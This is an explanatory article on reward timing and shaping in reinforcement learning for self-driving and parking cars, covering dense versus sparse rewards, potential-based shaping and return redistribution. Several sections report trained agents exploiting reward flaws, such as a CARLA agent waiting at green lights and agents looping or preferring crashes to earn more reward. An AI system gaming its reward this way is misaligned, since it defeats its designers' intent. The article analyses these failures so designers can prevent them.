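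Content can change the final score enormously even when the schedule stays fixed. Klęsk's parking car pays a penalty at every step, made up of a constant for time and three weighted terms: distance to the bay, heading error, and sideways offset from the bay's long axis. Klęsk trained 36 combinations of weights and inputs for 10,000 episodes each, and tested each on 1,000 new starting positions. The table shows the eight settings of the weights with one fixed set of inputs:

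| Distance weight | Heading weight | Sideways weight | Parked in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 34.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 43.0% |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 52.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 65.1% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 87.3% |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 99.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the order in the middle of the table may be partly luck, but the difference between 10.7% and 99.0% is not. A car two metres to the side of the bay needs several manoeuvres to get in, while a car 16 metres away and lined up with the bay can drive almost straight in. A reward based on distance alone ranks these two positions the wrong way round.

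Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, found a similar range in a parallel-parking task with a moving car in the other lane. Their reward combines per-step terms with a reward at the end of the episode, and an optimisation program tuned 11 reward settings and three learning settings together. Each candidate trained for 10 million steps and then made 1,000 test attempts, scored from 0 to 100 for position, heading and staying within the parking lane, with 0 for any collision. The candidates sampled at the start of the search averaged 26.7, and the best candidate reached 95.6. This compares an average with the best result of a long search, and the program also tuned the learning rate and exploration, so the difference is not due to the reward alone.

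Their winning car's score levelled off at about 50 during training because it was still taking random actions to explore, but it scored 95.6 without them. Two cars with similar training curves can therefore differ a lot in how well they drive. The claim that Osiński's car with sparse rewards caught up rests on such curves.

In traffic, too, changing what the reward includes can improve several measures at once. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added risk terms to a reward for progress. In dense traffic, the share of drives with a collision fell from 42.5% to 35.5%, while average speed rose from 2.42 to 2.91 metres per second.

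### New traffic and new roads

Osiński and colleagues split their scenes at random, so the test scenes come from the same two stretches of highway and seven roundabouts as the training scenes. Their results therefore measure how well a car handles new traffic on familiar roads. The dense scheme did better on that measure, subject to the doubts about noise and added reward.

A dense reward can fail badly on new routes. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, a car trained on a dense reward completed 95.3% of the overtaking routes it had practised but only 0.23% of new ones. A car trained on the sparse reward alone completed none of either. This doesn't contradict Osiński's experiment, because the two dense rewards differ. Osiński's dense reward gives credit for progress as well as the outcome, while the overtaking reward also includes terms for speed and lane discipline, which may suit the practised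 routes better than others. The overtaking experiment can't show whether a sparse reward would have transferred better, because the car trained on it never learned to overtake.

A car may park less reliably in new conditions for reasons other than its reward. Klęsk trained cars to park from starting angles across 90 degrees, then tested the best ones across 180. One car's success rate fell from 99.8% to 89.9%, and another's fell from 99.0% to 96.8%. Both had trained on the same reward with the same weights, but they received information about their position in different ways. Tao and colleagues trained and tested on the same 51 parking layouts, so their 92.2% success rate does not measure performance in an unfamiliar car park. They do report that success drops in open spaces, which were rare in training.

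The most favourable evidence for sparser rewards in new conditions comes from drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained some drones alone, with a reward at each step for getting closer to the next gate. Others raced an opponent and earned rewards for passing gates and for finishing a lap first. The racing drones did better, especially on tracks with obstacles, and their skills transferred more reliably from simulation to real flight. The obstacles forced drones to fly away from the next gate before they could reach it, which the progress reward penalises. A car steering around a parked lorry faces the same problem if its reward measures straight-line distance to the goal, but not if it measures distance along a route that already leads around the lorry. The racing drones also trained against an opponent, so their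 better transfer may be due as much to competition as to the reward.

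## What unintended strategies does each timing encourage, and how can they be found before training?

A reward for moving closer to the next gate unintentionally penalised a drone for flying around an obstacle. Such effects arise because training maximises the sum of many small rewards, and that sum can favour behaviour that none of them was meant to encourage. Designers can often detect the problem with arithmetic before training.

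### Payments that grow with time

Suppose a designer wants the car to wait properly at red lights and pays it 0.1 for each step it does so. With a gamma of 0.99, a car that waits forever collects

$$0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

This is more than many arrival rewards, such as the 1 in the 300-metre example or the 3 that Tao and colleagues give for parking. The arrival reward needed grows with distance. If the goal is 100 steps away and the drive itself earns no reward, the arrival reward must exceed 27 for setting off to be worth more than waiting, and at 300 steps it must exceed 204.

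If setting off now is worth $x$, waiting one more step first is worth $0.1 + 0.99x$, which is more than $x$ whenever $x$ is below 10. The same is true at the next step, so the car never leaves, even if it only ever plans to wait one more step. A time limit of 300 steps barely helps, because waiting is still worth 9.5. The reward should stop when the light turns green, which limits what the car can gain by waiting, unless it can stay where it is until the light turns red again.

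A moving car can also keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. Suppose it earns 1/300 for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Driving in a circle 20 metres across brings it 20 metres closer on every lap, so after 15 laps, or about a minute and a half, it has earned as much as it would for completing the route, and it can keep circling. If it also loses 1/300 for each metre it moves away, the net reward for a lap is zero (ignoring the discount). Knox and colleagues describe such loops as a well-known failure in reinforcement learning but found no blatant case in published driving work, perhaps because designers had already tuned their rewards to prevent them.

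Penalizing each time step causes the opposite problem. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step, to keep the car moving, and 10 for a crash. Without discounting, a 300-step drive accumulates a penalty of 30, so crashing immediately is better by 20 points. An immediate crash is also better than any other drive longer than ten seconds, unless the arrival reward makes up the difference. With a gamma of 0.99, the 300-step drive's penalty is only 9.5, which makes it slightly better than crashing, but raising the per-step penalty to 0.11 makes crashing better again. Knox and colleagues found a CARLA reward with exactly these two penalties, but it also rewarded speed, so an immediate crash was not the car's best option.

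The car may face this choice whenever it has to wait. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a static obstacle that blocks the road. A human driver would wait until it cleared, but a car penalized for every second of delay may earn a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle. With the undiscounted figures above, this happens once the wait exceeds ten seconds.

In each of these examples, the total reward depends on how long the episode lasts. A single reward at the end of the drive, worth 0.1 for each step spent waiting, would give the same undiscounted total, so the mistake lies in what the designer measures. Per-step rewards make this mistake easier to make, because the designer chooses a value for one step and the algorithm adds up hundreds of them.

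### Sensible steps, wrong totals

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation, taken on its own, and this led them to specify the wrong task. An example with three plausible numbers shows how. The car earns 0.1 for each step of orderly driving and 1 for arriving, and it loses 10 for a crash:

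| Drive | Return, no discount | Return, gamma 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely after 300 steps | 31 | 9.56 |
| Dawdles and arrives after 600 steps | 61 | 9.98 |
| Dawdles and crashes at step 500 | 40 | 9.87 |

With this reward, a slow drive that ends in a crash earns more than a prompt, safe arrival. Each number looks right on its own, because orderly driving is better than disorderly driving and crashing is worse than either. A better learning algorithm would only make the car delay its arrival more reliably. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward can look like an improvement because the car learns faster, even though the best driving it can reach gets worse.

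Reward terms for driving style can also make worse driving score higher than better driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, which Knox and colleagues found in one published reward, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### The car that waited at a green light

The best-documented case concerns Roach, a driving agent for CARLA that *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) introduced. Its reward adds up several per-step terms and a penalty for failure. The speed term is

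$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|s - s_{\text{desired}}|}{s_{\text{max}}}$$

where $s$ is the car's speed. Hand-written rules set the desired speed. It equals the maximum speed when the road is clear and falls to zero as an obstacle gets closer. At a red light, too, a stationary car earns the full 1 per step. At a green light with a clear road it earns 0, while a car at full speed earns 1.

Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. One model was doing so after about 2 million training steps. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green soon earns the full reward for speed again once the light turns red, without risking a collision.

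Waiting through a green light can earn a learner more reward than driving. Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and count only the speed term, with Roach's gamma of 0.99. When the light turns green, staying put is worth about 59, while driving perfectly forever is worth 100. But if the learner has a probability $q$ of crashing at each step, driving is worth $1/(0.01 + 0.99q)$, which drops to 59 when $q$ is about 0.7%. A car that crashes more often than about once every 14 seconds therefore earns more by waiting. This advantage disappears as its driving improves, which fits the finding that in many training runs the car eventually stopped waiting at green lights.

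Some of the unintended behaviour seemed to remain after training. In one fully trained example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 once it was past. Jaeger and colleagues presume it slowed to catch the next red. Slowing down at a junction also reduces the risk from crossing traffic, which could also explain the behaviour.

For a car that could learn to drive well, waiting at a green light is a *local optimum* because small changes in behavior lower the reward, although a very different way of driving would earn more. The problem was more severe when Jaeger and colleagues used the same reward with larger training batches. The car stayed still on many routes, losing reward for speed but still scoring well for position and heading.

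*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns of another local optimum, in which a car settles behind a slow vehicle because style and safety rewards conflict. Suppose the car's reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of its desired speed, minus 0.5 for each metre it is from the lane centre. Behind a vehicle travelling at half the desired speed, it earns 0.5 per step. If it moves half a metre to the side to begin overtaking, it earns 0.25 and is no faster. A complete overtake might take 50 steps that average zero, after which the car earns 1 per step. With 250 steps left, overtaking earns 200 and following earns 125 (undiscounted). Overtaking rightly earns more, but random deviations from following mostly score lower than following does. The survey cites no experiment in which this happened, so the evidence is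 weaker than for the green light.

### A ceiling set by the planner

More training can get a car out of a local optimum. It doesn't help when the rules behind the "desired" state are wrong.

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* acknowledges that Roach slows down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes on multi-lane freeways because the rules that set its desired speed during training counted those vehicles as obstacles. If the rules halve the desired speed for a car in the next lane, driving past at full speed earns 0.5 per step and slowing to the desired speed earns 1, so an algorithm that is better at maximising the reward will reproduce the mistake more closely.

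Roach's lane choice has the same limit. A route planner chooses the lane and exactly where to change lanes, and the episode ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle occupies the target lane at one of those places, the car has to stop and wait, even on a highway. Jaeger and colleagues often saw it collide instead of stopping.

Rewarding the car for agreeing with a planner gives the car little incentive to drive better than the planner's rules, whether the reward comes at each step or once at the end of the drive, based on average agreement. The rules may still be worth using if they are good and the car would otherwise learn nothing, but the designer has to accept this limit.

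### What an end reward leaves open

A reward of 1 for arriving avoids all of these problems, but it is the same for a smooth drive as for one with twenty emergency stops. With a gamma of 0.99, the rough drive's discounted reward is 22% higher if it arrives two seconds sooner. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers whose rewards leave out comfort altogether. Several of those rewards are given for speed or distance at every step, so giving rewards more often does not solve the problem unless the designer also measures comfort. The designer could also deduct points for harsh braking once, after the drive.

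Near misses are harder to deal with. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a penalty applied only to collisions gives a drive full of near misses the same score as a safe one. Suppose the car passes cyclists at 30 centimetres and hits one in every hundred on average. After 100 passes, there is still a 37% chance that it has never received the penalty. The average return does account for the risk, but the car has to hit cyclists to learn about it.

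An end reward made up only of penalties can encourage the car to stand still. Jaeger and colleagues discuss a published design that penalises only collisions and leaving the road. Standing still would be optimal under this design in traffic that reacts to the car. The car trained with this design learned to drive because it was also trained to imitate human driving, and because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and would run into a stationary car.

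Partial credit for progress can also give the same score to outcomes that passengers would value differently. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that reaches the destination on half its trips and never sets off on the rest. Both average 0.5 if the reward is the share of the route covered, whether the simulator gives it per metre or at the end. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes. A pass-or-fail reward separates the two, at 0 and 0.5, but it also gives nothing for a drop-off one street from the destination, which most passengers would find quite useful.

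### Penalising risk before the collision

A designer can give earlier warning by penalising danger at every step. *Balancing Progress and Safety* tests this at CARLA intersections without traffic lights. The car was trained at seven intersections and tested at three others. All versions of the reward included the same penalties for collisions and leaving the road, either of which ended the episode.

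The added risk term has two equally weighted parts. One depends on fixed clearances around the other vehicle or obstacle, and the other on how the learning car and the other vehicle or obstacle are moving. When the learning car is following another, the second part is calculated for a worst case in which the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the learning car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before braking gently. With the published settings, if both are travelling at 4 metres per second, the desired gap is about 4.7 metres, and the penalty shrinks as the actual gap grows beyond that. For crossing vehicles, the penalty depends on the time to collision: it is 0 at 7 seconds, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. When several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one contributes to the penalty.

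The experiment compared three rewards at three traffic densities, where 1.0 is the largest number of vehicles and obstacles allowed:

| Traffic density | Reward | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Progress and traffic rules | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | Plus style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Plus risk | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | Progress and traffic rules | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% |
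| 0.75 | Plus style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | Plus risk | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | Progress and traffic rules | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.0 | Plus style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Plus risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

In the lightest traffic, the style and comfort terms cut collisions from 42.5% to 35.5% before the risk term was added. Adding the risk term cut collisions by a further 21 percentage points on average across the three traffic densities. The car did not achieve this by crawling, since its average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 metres per second in the lightest traffic and fell only from 2.91 to 2.78 in the densest.

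The risk term also increased departures from the road by about 10 percentage points on average, from almost none to between 7% and 13% of drives. This offset nearly half of the reduction in collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* treats this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The departures are likely because the car earns more at each step by moving away from other vehicles, and sometimes moves too far. Success still rose by 9 to 15 points at every density, though the reported rates include no measure of spread across training runs.

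The experiment supports giving the car a risk signal before a collision, but it does not isolate the effect of timing, because the risk term also adds information about distance and speed that the collision penalty lacks. In the same study, an episode that runs out of time ends without a penalty, so the car loses nothing extra by waiting a long time at a busy intersection.

### Eight checks for a reward

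Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for finding such flaws. Failing any of the first five means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning. They applied the checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the papers in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate the returns of whole drives for nine.

| Check | What to look for | Survey result |
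|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Payments for a manner of driving, with no guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers shape the reward; none of the eight studied in depth discusses a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | Two drives that people rank one way and the return ranks the other way | In 7 of 9, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | The crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 requires safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
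| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained cars that the reward encourages | Nothing blatant; one racing car held the track centre too closely |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | All 10 lack at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the trained car performs well | All 8 teams that described their process |
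| 8. Incomplete description | No mention of end conditions, discount factor or step length, for example | 9 of 10 |

Some of these results depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues wrote their own list of what a driving reward should cover, and they call the fifth check highly subjective. One of the nine rewards in the second and third checks comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

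The second check is the easiest to carry out. One reward function gives the car its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car makes up for the penalty within two steps. Another, which closely resembles Roach's, gives the car 599 for crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route and 25 for staying parked.

Most of the checks can be done without a trained car, but the fourth starts from behaviour that someone has observed. Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return of the bad drive, changing the drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculating the return again. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. A designer who can imagine the bad behaviour can make the same comparison before training, as with the green light.

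### How often may the car crash before parking is better?

The third check, the indifference point, is the method behind the earlier comparison of fast and careful driving. Here it compares three drives: one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never moves. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when

$$\text{successful drives per crash} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

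One reward function in the survey is for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre path, a successful crossing time of four seconds, a 20-second time limit and no discounting.

- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$.
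- A parked car pays for 100 steps and returns $-1$.

The formula gives $9.1 / 1.8$, or about 5.1 successful crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing before the crash makes about 5.6 crossings of 20 metres each, so driving earns as much reward as staying parked if the car covers only about 110 metres per crash. Including the gamma of 0.99 used in training raises the distance to roughly 145 metres, which is still worryingly short.

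This is one of two rewards in the survey that rank a crash below staying parked. The other, for driving among pedestrians, is the strictest of the nine, at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix gives its crash return as −515.71, but the 1.02 kilometres comes from the value the published formula gives, about −2,342.) Knox and colleagues estimate that even this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The comparison is rough because it sets police-reported crashes on all kinds of road against short simulated drives in difficult places, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

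The calculation also shows how a per-step penalty weakens a collision penalty. Without the per-step penalty, the three intersection returns would be 1, −10 and 0, and the threshold would rise from 110 to 210 metres per crash. A longer time limit lowers the threshold because a parked car accumulates more per-step penalties. With the 60-second limit that the original study used where the view was blocked, the threshold falls to 47 metres per crash if everything else stays the same. Extending the time limit to let the car wait longer would therefore make reckless driving more attractive.

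The collision penalty in this example would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to match even the drunk teenagers' level of safety. An untrained car would then quickly learn to stay parked. To address this conflict, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, but they did not test this.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers mostly find flaws in a reward by training a car and watching what it does, then adjust the reward. This reveals a reward that makes the car drive in circles, but is less likely to reveal one that makes a crash every 110 metres acceptable, because the trained car may happen to crash less often than that.

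Tuning a reward can also overfit it to the test conditions. Designers usually tune with one learning algorithm and, Knox and colleagues suspect, with shorter training runs than the final one. The resulting reward may fail with another algorithm or after longer training. Booth and colleagues found evidence of such overfitting in their controlled study. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the reward suits the algorithm used for tuning.

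Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two situations. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are separate from the task's reward, because shaping is part of the learning method. A designer may also change the task's reward after seeing behaviour that reveals something new about what good driving is, but not just to make the car's training curve look better.

Two research tools make the search for flaws more systematic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours, including driving, matches a person's. This extends the second check from a single pair of drives to many, but the result is only as reliable as that person's preferences. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for test situations that are likely to expose a bad driving reward. In experiments with a simulated designer and six starting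 situations, this led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by apparent difficulty. One revealing situation was a road with only two other vehicles, where the car had a crash that a designer testing only in heavy traffic would have missed.

To address unsafe reward shaping, Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the task's own reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return for each. They also recommend a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

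## Can reward be paid earlier without changing which behaviour is best?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a designer can add a reward at every step without changing which policy is best, as long as each added reward is a difference between the scores of two successive situations. Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of shaping.

The score is the *potential*, written $\Phi$ (phi). It can be any function of the situation, and designers usually choose one that rises as the car gets closer to its goal. When the car moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

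$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a drive of only three steps, through the situations $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Discounted to the start, the three added rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
F_0 &= \gamma\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\\
\gamma F_1 &= \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\,\Phi(s_1)\\
\gamma^2 F_2 &= \gamma^3\,\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2)
\end{aligned}$$

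In the sum, $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_2)$. Only the two ends remain. For a drive of $N$ steps, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives in the same way that the added rewards come to

$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the first term disappears and $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The car's driving does not affect the starting state $s_0$, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. From any later state, the shift is minus the potential of that state, whichever action the car takes next, so the best action there does not change either.

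The cancellation happens on every drive, regardless of how the car chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the result therefore also covers policies based on a partial view of the surroundings, such as a car's view from its cameras. The result still holds if the potential is wrong or changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving the potential while the agent learns.

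Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. A particular bonus may still be harmless in a given task, but the designer has to show that separately.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The potential has to be zero at the end of every episode, including the bad endings. Grześ shows why with two exits from the same situation. One exit ends the episode with a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The other ends it with a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The current situation has a potential of 0, so with a gamma of 0.99 the shaped rewards are

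$$0 + 0.99 \times 1000 = 990 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 + 0.99 \times 10 = 109.9$$

The agent now prefers the worthless exit, and would for any gamma above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original choice between 0 and 100. In driving, the worthless exit could be a wrong turn that ends the episode a short straight-line distance from the goal.

A time limit also ends an episode, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero there too, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not set the potential to zero at their limit of 324 steps, because discounting shrinks the resulting error to about 4% of the potential. This is harmless in their tasks, where a successful episode takes around 20 steps, but on a 300-step drive an error of that size would be nearly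 as large as the discounted arrival reward.

The formula must also use the same gamma as the learning algorithm. Otherwise the intermediate terms do not cancel, and the remainder depends on how the car drives.

### Shaping the 300-metre drive

Let the potential be minus the share of the route still to cover. It is −1 at the start, −0.5 halfway and 0 at the goal, and the designer sets it to 0 after a crash or a timeout as well. The car still earns 1 for arriving, and gamma is 0.99. The last column shows a plain payment of 1/300 per metre, with no arrival reward, for comparison:

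| Drive | Arrival reward only | Arrival reward plus shaping | 1/300 per metre only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 300 steps | 0.049 | 1.049 | 0.317 |
| Arrives after 600 steps | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.166 |
| Crashes after 150 steps | 0 | 1 | 0.260 |
| Stays parked until the time limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Shaping adds exactly 1 to the return of every drive, so it also preserves the flaws of the arrival reward. Crashing and staying parked still earn the same return, and the car would still accept a 95% risk of crashing to halve its travel time.

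The feedback during the drive changes. The first step forward now earns 0.0133 instead of nothing, standing still at the start earns 0.01, and reversing by a metre earns 0.0067. Unlike with the flawed reward for waiting at a red light, the total here is fixed, so a car that collects more by waiting has correspondingly less left to collect later.

Undiscounted reward could easily mislead a designer who watches it during training. Over 300 steps, the parked car collects about 4.0, while the car that arrives collects 3.5, including its arrival reward. Discounting reduces the parked car's total to 1 because its rewards are spread over the whole episode, with a large one at the time limit.

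### Plain payment per metre

Many designers simply pay for each metre along the route. Without discounting, the payments add up to the distance driven, whatever the speed. With a gamma of 0.99, the 300-step drive is worth

$$\frac{1}{300}\left(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{299}\right) = \frac{1 - 0.99^{300}}{300 \times 0.01} = 0.317$$

At half the speed, the car earns 1/600 at each of 600 steps, for a discounted total of 0.166. Halving the travel time therefore makes the drive 1.9 times as valuable with a per-metre reward, compared with about 20 times with the discounted end reward, so the per-metre reward gives the car much less incentive to hurry.

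The partial credit creates a different problem, because a car that drives at full speed and crashes halfway has already earned 0.260, more than the slow car earns for the whole safe trip. Any full-speed drive longer than about 69 metres earns more than the safe one. Raising gamma to 0.999 makes the ranking more sensible, with the fast drive worth 0.864, the slow one 0.752 and the halfway crash 0.465. The car would then choose speed only if the risk of a halfway crash was below about 28%. Accepting a risk that high is still reckless, so a designer who rewards each metre at either gamma needs to add a crash penalty beyond the reward lost on the remaining road.

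A reward per metre is close to potential-based shaping: it equals $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for the potential above, without the factor $\gamma$. Compared with the correct formula, it subtracts 1% of the remaining share of the route at every step, which penalises time spent far from the goal. It also leaves the potential at −0.5 when a car crashes halfway, so the car never receives the other half of the reward. This is an advantage here because the reward per metre has to serve as the task's reward. A correctly shaped progress reward gives every drive the same total, so the car would learn nothing about the task from it without a separate reward for arriving.

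Even without discounting, a faster car can collect more progress reward if an episode lasts a fixed time instead of ending at a destination, because it covers more metres. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), which trains simulated highway drivers with different characteristics, removes this effect by normalising the progress reward by speed.

### The same best policy, but different learning

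Even if giving reward earlier is guaranteed not to change the best policy, the car may still fail to find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one, using PPO in a small grid world. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap lies between them, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. The agent sees only a small square of cells around it, has no memory, and receives a new map in every episode.

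They compared an unshaped end reward with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one based on the shortest path around the obstacles. Each row of the table averages ten training runs of 3 million steps:

| View | Potential | Average success during training | Success at the end | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
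| 7 × 7 | Straight line | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest path | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | None | 44% | 71% | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5 | Straight line | 45% | 71% | 58.2% |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest path | 79% | 89% | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although its advantage over no shaping was only just statistically significant with the larger one. The unshaped agent failed mostly because it did not find the gap, and the shortest path leads through that gap. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. For a car, the closer equivalent of the shortest path is distance along a planned route, which most driving simulators provide. But a planned route does not account for traffic, so a route-based potential cannot guide the car around a cyclist.

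Both potentials led to more deaths early in training because a crash resets the potential to zero, which gives the car the whole remaining shift at once. Halfway along the 300-metre drive, the step in which it crashes earns 0.5, while a step forward earns 0.008. The car gains nothing from this over the whole drive, because it gives up the shaping rewards it would have received later. But an untrained value function does not yet predict those later rewards, so at first a crash looks like an unusually good outcome.

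Adding a constant to the potential reverses the sign of the shaping reward for a crash. If the potential is the share of the route already covered, it rises from 0 to 1, and a crash halfway earns −0.5. But arriving also resets the potential to zero, so the last step earns a shaping reward of −0.997, which almost cancels the arrival reward of 1. After 99 metres, steps forward also earn negative shaping rewards, because multiplying the new potential by gamma reduces it by more than the extra metre adds. Standing still earns even less, but an algorithm that starts with all its values at zero may prefer any untried action to the correct one it has already tried.

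Müller and Kudenko analyse this dependence on starting values. In one experiment on a 25-by-25 grid, they used the ideal potential, which is the true value of each situation under the best policy. Every correct action then receives a reward of exactly zero, and every mistake a negative one. Q-learning still failed to settle within 100,000 steps when its value estimates started at −1 or 1, but it learned quickly when they started at or very near zero. They propose shifting the potential by a constant to suit the starting values, but warn that the shift distorts the rewards for ending an episode. This is a serious drawback for driving, where much depends on distinguishing an arrival from a crash.

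The starting values matter because shaping is a way of setting them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial values include the potential. Shaping is often the more practical method with a neural network, where one cannot simply write in a starting value for each situation. Changing the starting values does not remove a local optimum, though, and a network may settle into one before it has learned enough to leave.

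Khabibullaev and Dandekar found an example in an easier task, with a wall in place of the lava. With the smaller view, the agent learned to reach the goal in all ten unshaped runs, but in three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential it never did, and went round in loops until time ran out. In those three runs, as with the parked car above, timing out gave more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal. Two of ten runs still failed after the potential was shifted to penalise waiting, and the cause remains unknown.

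The same study got much worse results when it left out the balancing half of the formula, giving a bonus for each move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal but no penalty for moving away. None of 20 runs learned either task. Stepping endlessly back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was at most 1.

These results come from small grids and may not carry over in detail to a driving simulator, but the gap between theory and practice also appears in larger systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), which trains a humanoid robot to run, notes that choices such as the network and the exploration method can keep an agent from reaching the true optimum in reasonable time.

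### Moving the end reward to the steps that earned it

Shaping leaves the arrival reward at the end of the drive and adds guidance from a designer. *Return redistribution* moves the arrival reward to earlier steps, based on what is learned from finished drives. In RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a second neural network predicts the final return after every step, and the agent's reward for that step is the change in the prediction.

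Suppose the car succeeds on half of its drives and arrival pays 1. One drive might go like this:

| Event | Predicted return | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brakes in time for a pedestrian | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Pulls out in front of a lorry | 0.10 | −0.42 |
| Gets clear because the lorry brakes | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Arrives | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The rewards still add up to 1, but the car now receives a penalty for pulling out, even though it later arrives.

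The total reward for each drive stays the same even when the predictions are poor, because a final correction makes up any difference between the prediction and the actual outcome. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies therefore stay the same too. Their learning method assumes a gamma of 1, so if the prediction rises by 0.3 at step 10 and falls by 0.3 at step 200, the two changes cancel. With a gamma of 0.99, they leave a net gain of 0.23, so the car would benefit from raising the prediction early even if it later fell. Potential-based shaping avoids this because its formula includes gamma.

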